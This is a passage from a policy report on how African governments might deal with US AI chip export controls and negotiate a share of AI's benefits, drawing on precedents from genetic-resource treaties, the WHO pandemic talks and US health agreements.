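3. 50,000 × 0.85 kilowatts = about 43 MW.
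4. 43 MW ÷ 946 MW = about 4.5%.

A country's entire three-year quota would thus have filled less than 5% of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. By November, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, and the quota would have filled 4.1% of that site.

These figures leave out cooling. Including it would raise the total to between 51 and 60 MW on Epoch AI's usual assumptions. Older equipment would also use more power. Intelligent CIO North America reports 352 MW for 275,000 H100-equivalents at the original Colossus, and at that rate the chips in the quota would use 64 MW. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could have doubled its quota to about 85 MW of computing equipment. A company with its own national allowance could have bought up to 320,000 chips, or 272 MW.

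Most African countries would have run out of money and electricity for chips long before reaching the quota. Morocco might have been an exception. The 500 MW project planned near Casablanca could power between 420,000 and 590,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how much power goes to cooling. That is eight to twelve times the national quota, so the project would have needed an approved company as its owner or a special arrangement with the US government.

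### A rule that no coalition can block

The November rule would still apply if every African government rejected it, because a chip rule, unlike the Doha Declaration, does not need other governments' agreement. The closest precedent is therefore the American trade pressure of the 1980s, including Special 301.

Part of the November rule resembles that pressure. BIS says it will consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The United States could then punish a country's lax oversight of a data centre by penalising its unrelated exports, as it penalised Brazil's in 1988.

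Governments can still change a unilateral rule by working through people Washington needs. American activists helped end the trade pressure on South Africa over AIDS drugs. In 2025 the chip industry and allied governments objected to Biden's chip quotas, and the new administration dropped them. It might have done so anyway, so the objections may deserve only part of the credit. Even so, chip companies are the most obvious American allies for an African government seeking chips, because they want to sell them.

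This alliance would have limits because Nvidia gains from any sale, whether the buyer is a university in Accra or a foreign cloud company that uses Ghana for its cheap power. Nvidia has no particular reason to argue for local ownership or for access by African researchers, so governments would have to negotiate both separately.

### Minerals, energy, sites, markets and Chinese chips

African officials and analysts often point to five things that foreign AI companies or governments want from the continent. Each is judged here by whether it has changed a chip rule, which is harder than attracting an investor.

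The Democratic Republic of the Congo is the world's largest producer of cobalt, yet it was in the bottom tier in 2025 and still faces a licence requirement. American law ties both the tier and the requirement to the arms embargo, which offering minerals to the Commerce Department would not lift. Cobalt is also used mainly in batteries, so withholding it would hurt carmakers more than chip companies. Minerals may help a government win investment or a broader bilateral deal, but they have not won Congo an exemption.

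Energy attracts data centres only where a country has enough of it to spare. Kenya's geothermal power drew Microsoft and G42 to Olkaria, but electricity supply later became one of the project's difficulties. The richer Gulf states have both energy and capital, but some American analysts saw that as a reason for stricter rules. In April 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended keeping quota-like limits on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia because they might overtake the United States in AI.

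Hosting data centres or having many customers gave other countries little protection in November 2026. Malaysia and Singapore, which host many data centres, now need licences, as do Brazil and Indonesia, which are among the world's most populous countries. The rule exempts chips going to American companies there, which suggests that the US government wants to keep the business while controlling who else gets the chips. A host government has more influence over the companies. Before granting a company land, permits and a grid connection, it could require the company to reserve some capacity for local universities.

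Of the five, Chinese supply is the most plausible way to influence Washington. The Biden White House said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", so American officials evidently care whether buyers have an alternative. But Chinese companies' capacity is still limited. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, at 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. A threat to buy Chinese chips is credible for a project that needs a few thousand of them, but less credible for a 500 MW project.

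The protests and the change of president explain the May 2025 withdrawal better than any of these five advantages does. The advantages might still help an African government get a better contract from a cloud company.

### The case for controls and the case against

American officials argue that advanced chips can help hostile governments develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and monitor their citizens. Controlling only chip shipments would leave a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. Johnson cites reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed may have reached China. CNAS also calls compute America's "most defensible advantage" in AI.

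Critics doubt that broad limits achieve this. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the January 2025 rule implied a world in which a few countries dominate the rest, and that it might have the opposite of its intended effect. Smuggling gives some support to both sides, because it shows that China wants the chips badly enough to evade controls and that the controls don't stop all shipments.

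Export controls do not make the exporter's own laboratories safer. An American company can train a dangerous model on a million chips in Indiana without exporting any of them. African governments worried about a global accident therefore get less from these rules than they would expect from the security argument. They still have an interest in keeping large clusters visible, because any future limit on frontier training would be hard to enforce without a way to find the computers.

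The development case starts with access to computing power. *The grid inside the grid* (Awonusi, 2026) argues that African researchers and companies cannot take a meaningful part in AI if they must rent all of it abroad. Local data centers can keep data on the continent and support models for African languages. Defenders of the 2025 rule could answer that its quotas were far above what most African countries could use, and that small orders were exempt. This is a good answer for a university that wants 500 chips, but a weaker one for investors in large projects, who must plan years ahead while a US official can add their country to a list at any time.

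More chips do not automatically mean more development, though. Awonusi warns that the electricity deals behind Africa's new AI data centres may create private islands of reliable power inside public grids. In a city that already has power cuts, a 40 MW site running day and night will leave less electricity for other customers unless new generation is added. Chislett estimates that 40,000 AI chips across the continent would need more than 100 MW. That is more than 2.5 kilowatts each, about three times the figure per H100 above, but the estimate is reasonable because newer chips do more work and draw more power. Each of the first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2 used about 2.2 kilowatts before cooling and did the work of about two and a half H100s.

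CNAS's advice to let small quantities flow easily is a compromise that suits most African countries. Officials could focus on clusters large enough to matter for security, while hospitals, universities and local cloud companies bought what they needed without a licence. Morocco would have more to negotiate, because its planned site is as large as some American ones.

### Commenting by 19 January 2027

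Anyone can comment on the November rule through a public website until 19 January 2027. The African Group at the UN could ask for safeguards before the Commerce Secretary adds another country, with a clause such as "The Secretary shall publish the evidence of diversion and give the government concerned 60 days to respond. A designation shall end after two years unless the Secretary renews it with reasons." Under the second sentence, a designation would lapse if the Secretary did nothing, which would favour the buyer. Washington would give up little, since officials could renew a designation whenever the evidence justified it.

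BIS does not have to accept any of this, but the five newly listed countries have an immediate reason to support the request. Three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, co-sponsored the African Group's paper on medicines in June 2001. American chip sellers might endorse the same wording, since a sudden designation can disrupt their contracts too. Drafting the comment would take one official a few days.

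## Negotiating a share of AI's benefits

African governments have no vote on American chip rules, but they can ask the companies and countries that profit from AI to share the proceeds. They have to specify who owes what, and on what grounds.

| What could be shared | Who would owe it | Ground for the claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | AI companies, or the governments that tax them | Some of the profit comes from African data, labour and minerals | Nobody can calculate how much one country contributed to a model |
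| Access to models | Developers | Hospitals and schools need them and cannot pay the full price | The developer can raise the price or withdraw the model |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and rich governments | Most of the world's capacity is in a few countries | Chips need electricity and staff, and soon become outdated |
| Skills | Rich governments and companies | Governments have promised such help in earlier agreements | Trained people may emigrate |
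| Data rights | Anyone who trains a model on African data | The people and institutions that produced the data should control its use | Copies of much of it are already abroad |

The African Observatory on Responsible AI used two of these grounds in its submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It asked for Africans to receive a "fair share" of the economic value of their data and knowledge, a request based on contribution. It also asked for a global fund to build computing power in the Global South, especially in fragile states, a request based on need. Contribution can give a government more leverage than need, because a contributor may be able to stop contributing. African states have recently sought a share of the benefits from genetic resources and virus samples, both of which they could withhold.

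### Genetic resources, 1999–2024

Companies develop drugs, cosmetics and crops from plants and microbes found in poorer countries, sometimes using local knowledge and often without paying for it. In 1999 Colombia proposed that patent applicants disclose where such material came from. The proposal deadlocked WIPO members, who were about to adopt a treaty on patent procedures. *25 Years in the Making* (Goss, 2025) describes how WIPO's director general resolved the deadlock by proposing a separate committee on the subject. Developing countries had held up a treaty that others wanted, but they gained only a forum for discussion. WIPO members also had to agree every two years to renew the committee's mandate, or it would end.

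In 2009 the African Group at WIPO proposed that the committee start drafting a "legally binding" treaty. Some developed countries, above all the United States, objected to those words. An ambassador from New Zealand then brokered a mandate for an "international legal instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. This ambiguity helped the African Group, although an ambiguous mandate had helped rich countries at Punta del Este in 1986. In May 2024 WIPO members adopted a binding treaty by consensus.

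Under the treaty, a patent applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource must name the resource's country of origin or, if that is unknown, its source. Suppose a company seeks a patent on a malaria drug derived from a Malawian plant. Once the company names Malawi, the Malawian government can check whether the company had permission to collect the plant and whether it owes anything under Malawian law. The treaty sets no royalty. Its sanctions are weak, because applicants normally get a chance to correct an omission, and a government may not cancel a patent solely because the owner failed to disclose the origin. Governments can impose stronger sanctions in cases of fraud.

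Goss attributes the outcome to leadership, timing, personal trust and geopolitical changes that persuaded members to hold the final conference. This is an insider's view, since Goss chaired the committee from 2016 to 2022 and wrote the text on which the treaty is based. The African Union drew on that knowledge by bringing Goss to the conference as an expert. A split among rich countries probably helped too. The EU had proposed mandatory disclosure in 2005, and Switzerland had already put it into its patent law. Disclosure was also easier to accept than a payment because it costs companies little. After 25 years, developing countries had won a right to information, but they still have to negotiate payments case by case.

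### Vaccines in return for virus samples

In December 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples of the virus to the WHO's laboratory network. Vaccine makers needed the samples, but Indonesia had no assurance that it would get any of the vaccines. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) traces the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011 to this refusal.

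Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, manufacturers sign advance contracts promising WHO a percentage of their vaccines, antivirals or tests in the next flu pandemic, and industry pays an annual contribution to help countries prepare. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed contracts, which cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. It also reports that $350 million has been collected, or roughly $23 million a year. No flu pandemic has yet tested whether companies will deliver the vaccines.

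The framework applies only to influenza. WHO members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it cannot take effect until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Article 12 of the agreement, reproduced by The World and Japan Database (2025), already sets the main figures. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Binding contracts would secure these commitments, but only from manufacturers that take part, so the supply would depend heavily on what companies lose by staying out.

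The African Group at the WHO proposed a "federated" model in July 2026. (Egypt, Somalia and Sudan, which the WHO assigns to another region, negotiate with the group.) Countries would keep samples and raw genetic data at home or with hosts they chose. Users would have to register and accept terms before getting access, and manufacturers would also sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. These manufacturers would set aside 20% of their products, half as donations and half at cost, wherever the pathogen came from.

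The EU prefers a "hybrid" model that connects existing laboratories and databases and offers several ways to get access. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes standard contracts and what its negotiator calls a "transactional approach". But Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that both models provide for binding contracts. The two sides differ mainly over who must sign one, and when. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that full contracts for every user would slow early research, burden small companies and encourage some to avoid the system. African countries worry that without such contracts, a company could take the data first and bargain only once it had a vaccine to sell.

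In May 2026 WHO members extended the talks by a year and added binding contracts to the negotiators' mandate. That September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Another two-week round ended on 13 November without a final text. Members now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

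Countries that wanted firm duties to transfer technology did less well. The issue was the last one in dispute before members agreed on the main text in 2025, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). Article 11 asks governments to promote transfer "as mutually agreed", so companies have no duty to transfer technology unless they agree to.

### The American health agreements

The United States left the WHO and began seeking samples directly from individual governments. It signed its first health agreements, with Kenya and Rwanda, in December 2025, just as WHO members were scheduling another round of talks (Cullinan 2025, *US-Africa Bilateral Deals Steam Ahead*). By September 2026, 35 countries had signed, most of them African. Think Global Health's *Tracking the "America First" Bilateral Health Agreements* values 34 of these deals at $24.2 billion or more, but the recipient governments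 are due to pay about 40% of that, leaving roughly $14.5 billion from the United States.

Some governments also signed a separate agreement on specimens. Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* reports that the United States wanted samples and genetic data within five days of detection. This duty would last 25 years, although the aid runs only from 2026 to 2030. In return, the United States promises in its template to "prioritize" the supplying country's access to resulting products after meeting its own needs, at the same price the US government pays. The promise covers only products based "primarily" on that country's specimens. Many vaccines combine material from several sources, so Washington could argue that no single country qualified.

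At least 11 governments, all African, have signed specimen agreements with the United States. These weaken the African Group's position at the WHO because the United States may pass the samples to companies of its choice, which would then have less need for the WHO's system and its contracts. In October 2001 the Doha coalition stayed together when the United States offered its poorest members separate concessions, but it could live with having no deal, which many governments could not do in 2025. Uganda would probably have lost more than $1 billion in funding for HIV, malaria and other diseases by refusing, according to Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026), in *Digital Colonialism*.

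Even so, Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia rejected the American terms, mainly over demands for health data, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*. Zimbabwe also complained that it would have to share biological resources with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines, according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article for China's state news agency. Kenya and Tanzania accepted health agreements but reportedly signed nothing on specimens.

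Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda won a small improvement, the right to know when the United States passes a sample on, but their agreements also dropped the limit of ten outside recipients. Governments that signed may still be able to withdraw, since the template lets either side cancel the specimen agreement with a year's notice, according to Bass's *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement*. The terms on health data are harder to escape because they continue for ten years after cancellation.

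### How much bargaining power samples give

The flu framework produced contracts and payments after Indonesia withheld virus samples that manufacturers needed. James Love, whose organisation collected precedents for the Doha campaign, doubts that this would work again. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that companies can usually get a pathogen from another source, and that restricting access to data slows research everyone needs. He would instead require companies to share benefits when they ask a government to approve a product or allow its sale, because governments have more control at that point.

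Both Love and the African Group have a point. Indonesia had bargaining power because it had many of the H5N1 cases, but a virus that spreads as fast as COVID-19 did is soon available in dozens of countries, so the first country's bargaining power may last only weeks. Control over sales lasts much longer. But companies' most important markets are in rich countries, so Love's approach would depend on the EU and others enforcing duties for Africa's benefit. Without their help, African regulators would have to act together, and even then the threat to companies would be modest.

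### The record of TRIPS Article 66.2

These negotiations suggest that a promise of technology transfer will deliver little if it sets no amount and lets the giver decide what counts. Article 66.2 of TRIPS, on technology transfer to least developed countries, is three decades old, which is long enough to test this claim. Since 2003, developed countries have had to report every year on what they have done under it.

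Suerie Moon reviewed the reports for 1999 to 2007 and found that only 22% of the 292 programmes listed involved technology transfer targeting least developed WTO members. This supports the prediction, although a count of programmes doesn't measure their size or results. No one can know how much companies would have transferred without the article.

Article 66.2 binds governments but not the companies that own the technology. Under the flu framework, by contrast, manufacturers sign contracts for a stated share of their products. An AI agreement among governments would have the same weakness as Article 66.2. The US government could promise to encourage access to American models, but OpenAI would not have to supply any.

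Voluntary promises do deliver some benefits. Google is paying to train young Kenyans, for example, and a company can expect some of its trainees to become customers or employees. The prediction therefore applies better to technology that would help recipients compete with the company providing it than to training or cheap introductory access.

### The proposals for AI

Governments at the UN have accepted that contributions will be voluntary. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build AI capacity in developing countries. António Guterres has since called for a Global Fund on AI, and at the February 2026 summit in India he said its target was $3 billion. The Global Dialogue's mandate includes capacity in high-performance computing, as Research ICT Africa notes. African delegations can therefore bring up the fund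 there, although the Dialogue cannot make anyone pay into it.

The African Observatory proposes a compute fund but doesn't state its size or who would contribute. In the same submission, it advises the Dialogue against "granular, prescriptive rules". A fund needs such rules to determine who pays, how much and when, although avoiding them may be sensible when regulating AI across very different countries.

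Supporters of the Africa AI Fund hope to raise a much larger sum, $60 billion, from public, private and philanthropic sources. Much of this would presumably come from investors who expect a return. An African start-up may welcome that money, but investment is different from a share of someone else's profits.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. A company might agree because the promise costs nothing today and improves its reputation. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and higher rates above that.

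If world output is $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion. A company with a profit of $200 billion would pay 1% of the $80 billion above that threshold, or $800 million. OpenAI is losing money, so it would pay nothing. The clause insures against extreme concentration of wealth, but African governments could not use it to fund schools or data centres now.

It also matters who can change such a promise. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and planned to pass anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit an ordinary stake instead. African governments had no contract with OpenAI that gave them a say in the change.

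The headline figures for all these schemes describe very different kinds of money:

| Scheme | Figure | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund on AI | $3 billion | A fundraising target |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | A target that includes private investment |
| Windfall clause | 1% or more of very large profits | A proposed duty that no current loss-making company would trigger |
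| American health agreements | At least $24.2 billion | Planned spending, about 40% of it by the recipients |
| Flu framework | $350 million | Money collected |

Only the smallest figure records payments. Even planned government spending can arrive late. A year after the American health strategy began, Cullinan described "massive unspent Congressional funds".

### What 1% of OpenAI's revenue would buy

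A levy on revenue would raise money sooner than one on profits. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). A 1% levy would raise about $500 million a year, more than 20 times what the flu framework collects from industry. No government has agreed to such a levy, and it would add to the company's losses.

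At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, $500 million would buy the computing power of about 15,600 of these Nvidia chips. Running them would take about 13 MW before cooling, and that electricity would cost nearly $12 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Alternatively, $16 million of the levy would pay for a three-person AI negotiating team in each of the 54 African UN members, at the $300,000 per team estimated earlier.

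If the levy served the whole world, Africa would receive only part of the money, and its share would depend heavily on how governments divided it. The table uses assumed populations of 1.55 billion for Africa and 8.3 billion for the world, the internet figures from Okolo and Raji, and the World Bank's estimate that about two-thirds of people in extreme poverty live in sub-Saharan Africa.

| Rule for dividing $500 million | Africa's share | Amount a year | H100-equivalents it would buy |
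|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount for each person | 19% | $93 million | 2,900 |
| Equal amount for each UN member | 28% | $140 million | 4,400 |
| Equal amount for each person offline | 36% | $178 million | 5,600 |
| Equal amount for each person in extreme poverty | About 67% | About $333 million | 10,400 |

Africa would get more than three times as much under the poverty rule as under the population rule, so an African delegation should care about the formula as much as the rate. A 1% levy distributed by poverty would bring Africa more than a 2% levy distributed by population, and companies would resist it less. But large countries outside Africa would have reason to oppose the poverty rule, so the African Group might have to settle for a formula based on something like the share of people offline.

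Even under the poverty rule, the levy would come to only about 21 cents a year for each African. The American share of the health agreements, spread over five years, is about $2.9 billion a year, nearly six times the whole levy. A finance minister would be unlikely to risk the health money for the levy unless the levy covered many companies or had a higher rate. For instance, a 1% levy would have to cover $300 billion in revenue to raise the UN fund's $3 billion in one year.

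### The case for relying on falling prices

An economist might object that Africa does not need a levy because competition, including from open-weight models, is already spreading the benefits. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by far more than half each year. If it falls by 90% a year, the health ministry in the earlier example, which paid $500,000 for its nurses' model, would pay $5,000 for an equivalent one after two years. No plausible treaty would save the ministry as much, and negotiating one would take longer than two years.

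This is a good reason not to use scarce bargaining power to seek cheap access to older models. But lower prices do not help Africans who lack the electricity or phone they need to get online. Similarly, cheap generic AIDS drugs did not reach most patients until international funds helped pay for treatment.

Cheap models also give African workers and data owners no share of the revenue, and they do not show governments what the newest systems can do. African negotiators would do better to ask for things the market is unlikely to provide, such as internet connections in poor areas, test results, and payment for data that developers cannot get elsewhere.

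### Bargaining with data that companies do not yet have

Hospital records and new recordings of African languages are stronger bargaining assets than text already on the web, which developers have copied. In its health negotiations, the United States made large sums conditional on access to health data, which is good evidence of demand. Ghana's data protection chief said that the proposed agreement covered data models and reporting tools as well as records, and would have given ten American entities access without prior approval.

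Governments that want a share of the resulting products could use a common clause: "A developer that trains a model on a member's public health records shall supply that model to the member's public hospitals at cost for ten years. It shall report its deliveries every year. If a report is more than 60 days late, the developer's licence to use the records ends." The clause makes the developer responsible for acting, sets a price, and penalises inaction. Ending the licence would not remove what a model had already learned from the records, so hospitals would need to secure access to the model before training began.

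Patients would bear the risk of such a bargain. A cybersecurity expert told You and colleagues that nobody can reset an HIV status the way a bank resets a stolen password. A government should not offer patient records unless its law protects the people in them and an independent regulator can stop the transfer. African states would also need to agree on minimum terms before any of them signed, because otherwise a developer that Ghana refused could buy similar records from a neighboring country.
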